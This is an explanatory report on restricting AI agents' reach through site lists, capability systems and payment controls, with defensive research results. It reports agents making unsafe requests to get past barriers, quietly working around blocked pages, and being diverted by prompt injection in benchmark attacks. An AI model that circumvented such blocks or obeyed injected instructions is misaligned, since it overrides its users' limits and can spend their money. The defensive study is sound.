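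Agents are less likely to act unsafely when they can easily hand a task back. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes tests in which programming agents faced a barrier they had no legitimate way to remove. Without a tool for reporting the barrier, Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of runs, and the three models with the next-highest rates did so in 3% to 4%. The agents made these requests only after seeing enough evidence to know they should stop. When agents had the tool, they made unsafe requests in 29 runs, 24 of which involved Gemini 3.5 Flash. These were programming tasks, but a web agent that can easily report a blocked page may also be less likely to look for a way around it.

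Developers also have a reason to encourage agents to work around barriers, since users want agents that can cope when a page won't load. *AgentHeal* (2026) is a benchmark of how well web agents recover from barriers such as dead links, overloaded servers, and sites that refuse automated visitors or block certain countries. An agent that learns to find another source when a link is dead may do the same when its owner has deliberately blocked the page, unless it can tell the two apart.

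How effective a block needs to be also depends on its purpose. A court can reasonably be satisfied if people pirate fewer films, and Anthropic's missing blocklist entries changed its score by only a quarter of a percentage point. But if a block stopped 90% of an agent's unwanted purchases, the user would still have to pay for the other 10%.

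## What deny-lists and allow-lists each guarantee

A deny-list guarantees that the agent won't directly reach the sites on the list, while an allow-list guarantees that the agent won't directly reach any site not on the list. Neither guarantee covers what the agent does on a site it can reach.

Both guarantees hold only for traffic that passes through the check. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on Anthropic's servers, a list of approved domains (such as github.com) controls its network connections. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the list doesn't apply to connectors (links to outside services that the user has switched on), because their traffic takes a different path through Anthropic's servers. If one of those services could place orders, the agent could use it even if the service's domain wasn't on the list. When Claude Code runs on the user's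 own computer, a similar list covers the commands it runs but not its separate tool for fetching web pages. A company that relies on either kind of list therefore needs to know every way its agent can reach the outside world.

### Which mistakes people notice

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". A program can then use something only if someone has decided that it should. This is safer because in a large system people will inevitably give some things too little thought, and those things stay inaccessible.

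A mistake in an allow-list tends to block access that should have been allowed, and whoever needed the access soon finds out. Mistakes in a deny-list tend to allow access that should have been blocked. These may go unnoticed, because people doing their normal work don't usually test whether they can open things they shouldn't.

If an administrator leaves a supplier off an allow-list, someone will probably ask why the agent can't fetch the supplier's invoice, but a shop left off a deny-list causes no problem until the agent buys something there.

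Claude Code treats badly written entries in much the same way. Some network addresses are ambiguous when typed without brackets. If one appears on a deny-list, Claude Code blocks every valid reading of it. On an allow-list, it never permits more than the user wrote, and may ignore the entry. But a deny-list entry with no valid reading blocks nothing. So a typing error on an allow-list may block a connection the agent needs, while one on a deny-list may leave open a connection the user thought was closed.

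The same product doesn't follow this principle everywhere. An operating-system barrier called a sandbox enforces the list on the user's computer. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the agent's commands without it. Anthropic provides a setting that makes the program quit instead, and a company that depends on the list should turn it on.

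The argument for fail-safe defaults is weaker for web agents than for the people Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. A person who can't open a file complains, but an agent may find another way to finish the task and never mention the refusal. Developers can fix this by making the blocking system report refusals. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a firewall for GitHub's programming agent. When the firewall blocks a request, a warning appears on the pull request, the proposed change that a programmer reviews before accepting the agent's work.

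If an administrator mistakenly adds a site to an allow-list, the error can also go unnoticed, because the agent keeps working as usual and nobody has a reason to look. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and expected a designer who broke one to check whether the resulting trouble mattered.

### The case for deny-lists

Sometimes it doesn't matter much that a deny-list can fail to block the underlying action. A deny-list also takes less work than an allow-list, because a vendor can maintain one list for all its customers. With an allow-list, someone has to know which sites a task needs before the agent starts.

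For open-ended research, nobody may know in advance which sites the agent will need. Anthropic's *Network requirements* warns that when Claude looks for the full text of scientific articles, it downloads them from wherever a free copy is available. On a network that allows only listed sites, some of those downloads will fail. These failures may also be harder to notice than Saltzer and Schroeder expected. If the agent misses three relevant papers and writes its summary from the other twelve, the summary may look complete.

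Deny-lists also suit sites where the visit itself does the harm, and they reduce an agent's exposure to hostile pages. If an agent comes across hidden instructions by chance, blocking half of the pages containing them should prevent roughly half of those encounters. An incomplete list is therefore still useful, although it does much less against an attacker who can set up a new site.

Wrongly listing a site does even less harm if the agent asks the user instead of giving up. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google did this for the agent in its browser. Before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as those for banking or medical records, it must ask the user to confirm. Anthropic now treats financial sites similarly. If a harmless site is on such a list, the user only has to click to confirm, so whoever maintains the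 list can include doubtful cases.

### Programming agents with the network off

Allow-lists work best when someone can say exactly what a job requires. Vardanyan argues, for example, that if an agent's job is to extract data from a company's customer database and update Salesforce, a service for managing sales, software should restrict it to those two domains. The agent then can't visit an attacker's site or send data there, whatever instructions it encounters.

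Programming is often predictable in this way, and several vendors block the network by default for agents that write code. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, when its Codex agent runs on OpenAI's servers, setup scripts with full internet access first install the software the project needs. OpenAI then turns access off before the agent takes over, unless the user has chosen otherwise. This works because most of what the agent needs is already on the machine. OpenAI also keeps access off by default when Codex runs on the user's own computer.

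A user who turns access on for the server version can start from an empty allow-list, choose a preset list of 71 domains that programmers commonly need, or allow everything. OpenAI illustrates the danger with a bug report that contains a command for the agent to run. The command sends a description of the user's latest code change to an outsider's server. If that server isn't on the allow-list, the agent can still mistakenly run the command, but the description doesn't reach the outsider.

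Other vendors start from a longer list. On Anthropic's servers, Claude Code can by default reach about 200 listed domains and groups of domains, mostly for downloading software, storing code and using cloud services. GitHub also gives its agent a recommended allow-list. A project's owner can extend the list, replace it with a stricter one or turn off the whole firewall. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Balanced" policy that already permits common programming sites and a "Locked Down" policy that permits only what the user adds.

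The practice isn't universal. Claude Code's sandbox on a user's own computer is off by default, although its list of allowed domains starts empty when the user turns the sandbox on.

### Lists for browser agents

Some companies also limit browser agents to approved sites. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) recommends that organisations start with a short list of approved sites for its agent. By May 2026, Microsoft was offering a limited preview of the agent, which runs only on sites the organisation's IT staff designate (*New in Edge for Business*, 2026). Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot* describes a ready-made list of common work sites that administrators can switch on.

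An organisation's allow-list has to cover everything its employees do, but an allow-list for a single task can be much shorter. In the original side panel of Claude in Chrome, users can choose to approve a plan before Claude starts work. The plan names the sites Claude intends to use, and Claude has to ask again before using any others. If a plan to compare printers included the user's email site, the user could notice and remove it.

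Anthropic has dropped this step from the newer side panel, which by November 2026 was replacing the original on most plans. By default, software in the new panel reviews each action, and the user sees fewer requests. Users who want to approve Claude's work themselves do so as it goes along, and can allow a single action or everything on a site. Approving sites one at a time still limits where the agent goes, but the user never sees the full list, so it is harder to notice a site that doesn't belong.

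Google's design for Chrome creates an allow-list for each task so the user doesn't have to write one. When the agent proposes a site, a separate AI model checks whether it is relevant to the user's request. This model doesn't read web pages, so a page can't directly influence the result. The design greatly reduces the work of keeping an allow-list, but it weakens the guarantee because the model may approve a site that the user would have left out. The browser can still reliably keep the agent away from sites that the model has rejected.

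### A shop to read but not to buy from

Suppose a user wants an agent to check a shop's prices without ordering anything. An allow-list that includes the shop permits both actions, and one that omits it prevents both. A deny-list has the same problem.

Google's plan for Chrome comes closer because it divides the approved sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. With the shop in the read-only group, the agent could see the price but couldn't press "buy". Google hadn't fully built this when Parker described it in December 2025, since the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Some shops also show a price only after the customer chooses a size or types a search. To see the price there, the agent would need permission to click and type, which would also let it press "buy".

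An administrator can also list more specific addresses. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound connections*, a guide to its NemoClaw software, describes rules that can specify a path, the part of an address after the site's name. If a shop keeps its checkout under a separate path, the administrator could allow the product pages and leave out the checkout. But someone would have to learn how each shop arranges its pages and check again whenever the shop changed them.

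For its own staff, OpenAI restricts Codex to saved copies of web pages. A saved copy of a shop's page shows the price but can't take an order, so this approach passes the test if the user can accept a price that may be out of date. Like the read-only group in Chrome, it limits what the agent can do with a site, which a simple list of sites can't do.

### Platforms with many functions

The same difficulty is greater on a platform with many uses. OpenAI's preset and Anthropic's default list both include github.com, where programmers store code. Anyone can also publish or join discussions there, and users can pay developers through sponsorship pages. Docker warns that allowing such a broad domain permits access to everything on it, including user-written content. Anthropic warns that doing so can also let private data leak out.

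Anthropic's default list also includes every address that ends in "amazonaws.com". Amazon provides these addresses to customers who rent its computers and storage, so this one entry covers material from a great many strangers. The allow-list still guarantees that the agent can't reach unlisted sites, but nobody has looked at most of the material this entry permits.

Administrators can partly deal with this by combining the two kinds of list. In GitHub's *Network Permissions*, a guide to its automated workflows, blocked domains override allowed ones. A company could allow all of its own sites and then block the one that handles payroll. But the administrator again has to list every dangerous site among those allowed, and any that is forgotten stays open without anyone noticing. Microsoft's *Browsing with Copilot Blocked URLs* gives the example of allowing every site and then blocking particular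 ones, which uses a setting called an allow-list but works as a deny-list.

### How allow-lists grow

Few people get an allow-list right the first time. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error", and it updates its preset in response to feedback. Anthropic advises starting with a restrictive list, which implies that the list will grow.

An allow-list grows because each refusal gives someone a reason to add a site, while people are much less likely to notice and remove an unnecessary entry, which causes no failures. The reason for preferring an allow-list is also that people notice missing sites and correct them.

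Permanent approvals speed this up. When Claude Code asks to connect to a new domain, the user can approve it for the current session or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which also covers future sessions. A domain approved for one job in March may still be open during an unrelated job in June. Vardanyan also warns that people who face too many requests start approving them out of habit. In a company, individual programmers can add domains to the administrator's list unless the administrator has locked it.

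Approvals that expire are a good remedy. In automatic mode, Claude Code can name the domains a command needs. A separate model reviews them along with the command, and if it approves, the domains are open only while that command runs. The next command starts from the original list.

OpenAI (2026) reports that it combines both kinds of list when its own staff use Codex. It allows the sites it expects the agent to need, blocks some it doesn't want the agent to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also logs allowed and refused connections to see where its rules need adjusting. An administrator with such a log could remove allowed domains that no agent has used for months, which would counter the allow-list's tendency to grow.

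### Two tasks under each list

The better choice depends on the task. For example, suppose an agent's browser is signed in to 200 shops that each have the user's card on file. An unwanted order at any of them counts as one harmful action.

One agent has to recommend a printer. Sixty sites would be useful to it. Thirty of them are among the 200 shops, and the other 30 are review sites and manufacturers' pages that sell nothing. Another agent has the fixed monthly task of copying invoice totals from three suppliers' sites into the company's accounting system, so it needs exactly four sites. The three suppliers are also among the 200 shops, and the accounting system can't make payments.

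A deny-list for financial services blocks none of the shops or useful sites. Adding the "Shopping" category blocks 180 of the 200 shops, including all three suppliers and 27 of the 30 that would help with the printer.

For the printer, the user might begin with an allow-list of ten sites, four of them shops, and later add the other 50 as the agent requests them. For the invoices, the user can list all four sites at the start.

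| List | Printer: harmful actions left open | Printer: useful sites refused | Invoices: harmful actions left open | Invoices: useful sites refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny financial services | 200 | 0 of 60 | 200 | 0 of 4 |
| Deny financial services and shopping | 20 | 27 of 60 | 20 | 3 of 4 |
| Allow-list at the start | 4 | 50 of 60 | 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Allow-list after additions | 30 | 0 of 60 | 3 | 0 of 4 |

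For the invoices, the allow-list is clearly better. It leaves three harmful actions open and blocks nothing the agent needs. The broader deny-list leaves 20 open and also stops the agent from doing its job.

The choice is closer for the printer. The starting allow-list prevents nearly all the harmful actions, but it also blocks most of the useful sites. Adding the rest takes 50 approvals and raises the number of harmful actions from four to 30. That is still far fewer than 200, but the agent has to find those 50 sites before it can ask for them, and it may miss some if it can't search freely. A user who mainly wants a thorough comparison might reasonably choose the first deny-list and prevent purchases some other way.

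An agent that sometimes orders things by accident has fewer chances to do so with three shops open than with 200. An attacker would have to get instructions onto one of the four approved sites, or into something else the agent reads. But the user's maximum loss may be just as large, because the card's limit hasn't changed. The last three shops are on the suppliers' sites, which the agent has to open to read the invoices, so no list of sites can block them without also stopping the task.

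## Granting narrow capabilities instead of blocking places

A list of sites can't let the invoice agent read invoices on its suppliers' sites and also prevent it from placing orders there. The user could instead give the agent the right to read invoices but not to place orders. Computer scientists call such rights capabilities and have worked on them since the 1960s.

### What a capability is

Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the thing it names. It picks out one particular thing, such as a file, and also permits a particular use of it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introduction for programmers, points out that the right to read a file and the right to write to the same file are different capabilities. (The word has nothing to do here with what an AI model is able to do.)

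"Unforgeable" means that a program can't create a capability for something it has no access to. File names and web addresses are different, because anyone can type any name or address. An agent can type the address of a supplier's order page as easily as that of its invoice page, and whether the site accepts an order depends on which account is signed in.

Capabilities help designers follow the principle of least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, by giving each program only the privileges its job requires. An error then does less damage, and anyone investigating a misused privilege has fewer programs to check. Miller and Shapiro use the card game Solitaire to show how far ordinary computers are from following this principle. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and perhaps save a file. But it runs with all the player's authority,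 so it could search their email and sell what it found without breaking any system rules.

### Rights that apply without being chosen

Solitaire could read the email because of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro) defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a door that opens automatically for anyone who is allowed through. Someone with a set of keys, by contrast, has to choose which one to use.

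A signed-in browser sends the user's cookies with every request, whatever the agent's click was for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes any access that a user delegates without limits as ambient authority, which the agent can reuse in other tasks. If a user signs in to a supplier's site so that the agent can fetch an invoice, the agent can also place orders there during its next task.

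*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about the trouble this can cause. Hardy worked at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler kept statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the company let it write to any file there. The same directory contained the billing file, BILL.

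Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer entered BILL, the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had some authority from the customer and some from the company, but no way to indicate which it was using.

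He considered making the compiler refuse the name BILL, which would have been a deny-list with one entry. But the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Refusing everything in SYSX would have stopped people with a good reason to write there. The company then let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. In a capability system, the company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the output file. A customer without a capability for BILL could not send the output there.

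A web agent is a deputy too, because it acts with the user's accounts while reading text from strangers. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested whether text on a page could lead browser agents to authorise something the user's task had never named. All 73 attacks succeeded without a defence, but none of 70 succeeded when the service compared each request with the task.

Capabilities make this confusion easier to avoid, but they don't rule it out. Miller and colleagues warn that a program with many capabilities can still become confused if it tries each one until something works. An agent that responds to a refusal by trying every other capability it holds would have the same problem, so giving it only a few is safer.

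### Two ways to copy a file

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that do the same job. The first, "cp foo.txt bar.txt", copies one file to another. cp receives only the two names and has to find and open the files itself. Since the user might type any name, cp needs the right to read and write every file that the user can.

The second command, "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", has the same result. This time the shell, the program that interprets the user's commands, opens both files and hands them to cat, which needs no other access. (On an ordinary Unix system cat has all the user's authority anyway, but it would copy the file just as well without it.)

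Most requests to web agents resemble the cp command in that they name something without giving access to it. If the request is "Copy the total from last month's invoice", the agent needs the user's login to find the invoice. If the user downloads the invoice and attaches it to the request, the agent can read the total without being signed in to the supplier's site, but the user has to do some of the work they wanted to avoid. A small program that can only sign in and download invoices could do that work each month.

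### Removing, narrowing and expiring

The simplest restriction is to take away a tool. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and argues that it should receive high-risk ones only when a task calls for them. If the invoice agent works through a few special-purpose tools and none of them can place an order, nothing it reads can make it order from the suppliers through those tools. But a browser agent uses the same clicking tool to open invoices and place orders, so taking that tool away would block both.

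A developer can also narrow a tool instead of removing it. Habitat Chronicles describes a small program that sits in front of a file, passes on requests to read it, and offers no other operation. A similar program in front of a supplier's site could return invoices and past orders but have no way to submit a new order.

When the task does include a risky action, such as ordering the replacement printer, the right to take that action can expire. For example, the user might allow one order within the next ten minutes. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a vault that keeps the user's credentials and can give the agent a short-lived token for a single request. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) argues that rights should last only as long as the current task rather than a whole session.

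The user may also want to withdraw a right early. Miller and colleagues explain how, again using two programs called Alice and Bob. Alice gives Bob a go-between that forwards his requests, instead of her own capability. When she tells it to stop forwarding, Bob loses access, and so does anyone he has shared the go-between with.

### AC4A: one set of permissions for APIs and web pages

A rule like "read but don't submit" is easy to enforce when a program offers reading and submitting as separate operations, but a web page mixes them. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a system that applies the same permissions to web pages and to APIs, which let programs send requests directly to a service.

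1. Each application describes what it contains as a tree. A calendar, for example, has years divided into months and days. The application also defines actions, usually read, write and create.
2. The user grants permissions, each of which pairs part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026.
3. When the agent calls an API, AC4A intercepts the call. A function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs.
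4. AC4A subtracts the permissions that the user has granted. If any part of the need remains, it refuses the call and shows the user what was missing.
5. On a web page, a configuration file links buttons and other parts of the page to the same resources and actions. AC4A puts a dark box over any linked part that the agent lacks permission for, before the agent sees the page. It checks again whenever the page or the permissions change.

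Sharma and Grossman first tried this on a tic-tac-toe game, to protect its record of past games. With no permissions, the agent couldn't see the record. With read permission, it could see the games, but the delete buttons stayed covered until it also had write permission.

They then had an agent book a flight using Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Permission to read the calendar for June didn't let the agent read July or add an event in June. The agent could look at flights once it had permission to read them, but it couldn't book one until the user granted permission to create a booking for that flight. Reading the card details in the wallet required another permission.

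The researchers triggered the forbidden requests deliberately and reported no success rates. The demonstrations therefore show that the same permissions can work in both places, but not how often an agent would finish ordinary work under them. The separate check on the wallet protects the user's money only if the agent needs the wallet to pay. If Expedia already had a card on file, an agent with permission to create the booking could charge that card.

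On the suppliers' sites, a user could permit the agent to read invoices but not to create orders. If the configuration identified every way to order, the agent could do its job with no harmful actions available, whereas the allow-list left three.

That condition matters because AC4A leaves any part of a page that the configuration doesn't mention visible and usable. This is sensible for headings and menus, but it means the configuration works like a deny-list within the page. If the configuration omits a "reorder" button, the agent can press it.

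AC4A's permissions also last until the user removes them. An agent with permission to change one event on a certain day could later delete another event on the same day. And AC4A can't yet compare amounts, so a rule such as "check out only below $200" would require treating checkouts below that amount as a separate kind of resource.

### AGENTCAP: a capability for each request

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which an agent starts with no standing rights and gets a short-lived capability when it asks to use a tool. Under the paper's sample policy for a bank, an agent that wants to send money must state a permitted purpose, such as paying a bill, and already hold the right to check the balance. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's own instructions. If an attacker has written an account number into a transaction record,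 the system refuses the transfer even if the purpose looks valid, because the recipient appears only in untrusted text.

Ordinary software makes these checks, without relying on the model's judgment. If the request passes, the software issues a signed token for one transfer, valid for 30 seconds. A separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) points out that older capability systems trusted programs to protect their own credentials, which would be unwise with a language model. AGENTCAP ties each token to one agent and one session, so an unrelated agent that obtains a token can't use it.

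An agent can delegate a token to a helper in the same session, but only for the same action on the same resource. The helper's token can't last longer or allow more calls than the original, and each delegation reduces the number of further delegations allowed.

AGENTCAP revokes capabilities when an agent behaves suspiciously. Each agent has a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after a refused request or an abnormal result. Three of these in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses its rights to change anything after the second and all its rights after the third. An agent that responded to a refusal by trying one substitute after another would therefore soon have to stop.

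The score recovers slowly, because each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so under the default settings a single refusal would stop the agent from paying anyone until it had produced 79 normal results. That seems harsh if the refusal came from a mistake in the policy.

In one small test, a task required four of the eight available capabilities. AGENTCAP issued only those four, and the agent could still take every legitimate action. Ambient authority would have given it all eight. In another test, AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls. A simpler system that limited only the time and number of calls let eight calls through before reaching its limit, which shows that such limits don't separate good requests from bad ones.

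Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test whether text in emails, documents and other tool results can divert an agent from its task. They ran 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, using two OpenAI models.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AGENTCAP | User's tasks completed under attack, without and with AGENTCAP |
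|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 69.9% |

When there was no attack, agents completed 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks with AGENTCAP than without it. The researchers ran each test only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the drop in successful attacks is too large to be.

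Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only aimed to make the model write something, which a check on tools can't prevent. Others used details the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or reached the agent through a field the policy hadn't marked as untrusted.

The researchers wrote each policy before running the tests, but they could see the benchmark's tools and user tasks as they wrote. The results therefore show what a careful policy can do for known jobs, such as copying the invoices every month. A policy for requests that aren't known in advance would probably have to be looser or refuse more. The researchers also haven't yet tested the system against attackers who adapt to it.

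### Permissions declared by the website

A website's owner knows best which button places an order. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that owners publish such information in a file called agent-permissions.json. Some of its rules cover parts of a page, so an owner could forbid agents to click a certain button or limit them to ten posts an hour. Other rules are guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users. The file can also direct agents to an API that does the same job as the page.

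The proposal is modeled on robots.txt, a file that websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages not to visit. Nothing forces a program to obey it. The major search engines obey it, but programs that collect data in bulk often ignore it.

The new file is likewise "non-enforceable by design". It sits on the website, while the software that would read it and block a click runs on the agent's side. The file has no effect unless the agent's developer builds in that check, which lets the software block a forbidden click whatever the model decides. The guidelines also require the model to follow them, because the software can only add them to the model's instructions. Marro and colleagues warn that a hostile site could use the guidelines for prompt injection.

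Developers have some reason to cooperate, since websites may be less likely to block agents that follow the rules. Many sites now block every agent because they can't tell which will behave, and the researchers hope that site owners will instead block only those that break the rules.

The file states what the website's owner wants, though, and shop owners generally want orders. Marro and colleagues note that many online shops are trying to attract AI agents. A user who wants to prevent spending can't expect the printer shop to forbid it. The file could still help if it identified the "buy" button, because a system such as AC4A could then apply the user's own rule to that button.

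### Websites without clean boundaries

Narrow rights are useful only if someone can separate the parts of a site used for reading from the parts used for spending money, and ordinary websites weren't built for this. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working configuration for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but they warn that such files break when a site changes its pages, which they consider AC4A's biggest practical limitation. Some sites also randomise their buttons' internal names to prevent automated copying. Even a correctly labelled checkout button can charge for a warranty that the shop added to the basket.

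One response is to put the check where the boundary is clearer. Meng and colleagues check the request that the browser sends after a click, and an API usually has separate operations for reading and ordering. But Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that the precision of such checks still depends on how well the rules match the requests they control.

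A much simpler measure is to sign out. An agent comparing printers rarely needs an account. In a browser profile with no logins and no saved cards, it could open all 60 useful sites from the earlier example, and none of the 30 shops among them could charge the user's stored card. The agent might still place an order payable on delivery, but otherwise signing out works better for this task than any of the lists. It doesn't work for the invoices, which the agent can see only when signed in. For those, the user needs a narrower tool or a second account that the supplier has limited to viewing.

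### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which rights each task needs, and mistakes are easy to make. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran an automatic check on their own policy for a customer-service agent, they found that the agent could never delete a customer's record, because one rule required a right that another rule prohibited. Zhou and Zhang write that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user hands over the task, so nobody can list every right in advance.

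A language model can write the policy, but the results so far are mixed. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AGENTCAP with Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates rules for each task. Both stopped about the same share of attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but under attack the agent completed 59.6% of its tasks with Progent and 74.9% with AGENTCAP. Progent's rules often blocked legitimate details that the model hadn't anticipated.

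An attacker might also manipulate the model that writes the rules. In one mode of AC4A, a model grants whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. Sharma and Grossman call this mode "not secure at all" apart from the record it keeps. In AC4A's safer modes, the user approves each permission. Zheng and colleagues have a model draft the rights and a fixed program check them before the agent changes anything.

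Habitat Chronicles replies instead that people often show what they want to permit in the course of ordinary work. When someone picks a document from a list to edit, the computer could give the editing program access to that document alone, without the user having to write a policy or answer a question about permissions. Similarly, a user who selects three invoices for an agent also grants it access to them. This works less well when the user wants the agent to find things for itself.

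### Harmless rights that combine

Two rights can each seem harmless but be dangerous together, such as the right to read an old email containing a card number and the right to fill in a shop's payment form. OAuth, a standard way of delegating access online, lets one service act for a user on another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth and other standard ways of delegating access don't limit which permitted operations an agent may combine.

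AGENTCAP lets the policy's author forbid pairs of capabilities. Once an agent holds one capability from a forbidden pair in a session, the system refuses to issue the other. It can also check every pair in advance. The customer-service policy had eight capabilities, which form 28 pairs, and it prohibited six of them. The check found no permitted pair that would let the agent both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company.

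Checking pairs of rights doesn't catch every dangerous combination. Three rights may be dangerous only together, and AGENTCAP can forbid that combination only by forbidding every pair among them, including the harmless ones. An agent might also read information in one session and use it in another, which the researchers leave to future work to track.

Forbidding a combination of capabilities can also prevent useful work. If an invoice contains an error, the user may want the agent to email the supplier about it. A rule that stops an agent from both reading financial records and sending email would block that message. It would also block any email asking a colleague to buy something the agent can't order itself.

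## Placing the limit on the payment

To prevent an agent from ordering on a supplier's website, someone has to find every button and form that can place an order there. A limit on the payment doesn't require that search, because it applies afterwards, whichever button or form the agent used. In the earlier example of 200 shops that all charged one card, blocking the card did as much as blocking every shop. Researchers have found a real market with much the same structure.

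### Three banks behind most of the spam

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for the part of the junk-email business that sellers would find hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, and studied the shops that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or counterfeit software. These shops used 69,002 domains but belonged to only 45 affiliate programs. (An affiliate program runs the shops and collects the money, and pays independent spammers a commission for bringing in customers.)

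To find out which banks took the money, the researchers attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card. Of these, 76 were authorised, and the card issuer's records showed that only 13 banks had handled those payments for the sellers. Three banks served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam.

This figure is a share of the advertising, not of sales. Medicines accounted for about 93% of the spam it covers, so it mainly describes online pharmacies. The researchers also assumed that each program used the same bank for all its shops. Their repeat purchases supported this assumption, with two exceptions.

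The banks were a bottleneck because they were few and hard to replace. Domain registration was also concentrated, with one company registering almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a seller who lost a domain could buy another for as little as a dollar. Arranging a new account with a bank took days or weeks. McCoy and colleagues add that a seller who lost an account could also lose hundreds of thousands of dollars that the bank had held back to cover refunds and fines.

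### What sellers did when they lost their accounts

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programs and their banks for two years. During that time, companies whose products the sellers were counterfeiting began placing undercover orders and reporting them to the card networks. The networks traced each payment to the merchant's bank and told it to deal with the seller or face fines. In June 2011 Visa also classified pharmacies as high-risk merchants and set stricter conditions for banks that took on new ones.

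A focused campaign devastated card sales of counterfeit software, but less careful campaigns against pharmacies did less damage. Some programs closed, while others turned to riskier ways of taking payment or completed fewer orders. The surviving sellers also developed countermeasures, so campaigners had to keep adjusting their methods.

The sellers found substitutes, but worse ones. They had little choice, because customers mostly paid by card. At one large online pharmacy, more than 95% of revenue came through the card networks. McCoy and colleagues observed other people's campaigns rather than running an experiment, and Visa changed its rules in the same period, so it is hard to say how much each measure contributed.

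These sellers can apply to another bank, but if the user's bank refuses an agent's only card, the agent can't pay unless the user has left it another payment method.

### A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

A user can create a similar bottleneck by controlling what the agent pays with. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet for AI agents, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is available first to American subscribers to the company's Pro plan, through its personal agents, which it calls dots. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes the main steps. For the printer, they would go like this:

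1. The user adds a card to the wallet, which they only have to do once.
2. The agent chooses a printer and prepares the order.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.
4. The card network issues a payment token, which stands in for the real card and has its own card number, security code and expiry date.
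5. The agent pays the shop with the token. The charge goes to the real card, but neither the agent nor the shop sees that card's details.

The approval in step 3 works the same way at every shop, so nobody has to list or label the shops first. But it depends on the user reading the screen before approving.

The token also protects the card number, because if a web page contains hidden instructions to reveal the user's card details, the agent has none to reveal. The harm from a stolen token depends on where and how often it works. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a similar wallet, in which the user approves each request and the agent receives a one-time card or token. The wallet can limit it to a set amount, currency and merchant. Visa ties each of its tokens for OpenAI's agents to a specific agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents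 can shop and pay*.

A one-time card would probably also stop the charge at the end of a free trial, because the card would no longer work. The user might still owe the money, though.

OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to the agent completely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) adds that users would approve these limits in advance, with safeguards such as biometric checks. The agent could then buy a printer without asking again, so the limits would have to replace the approval that users give now.

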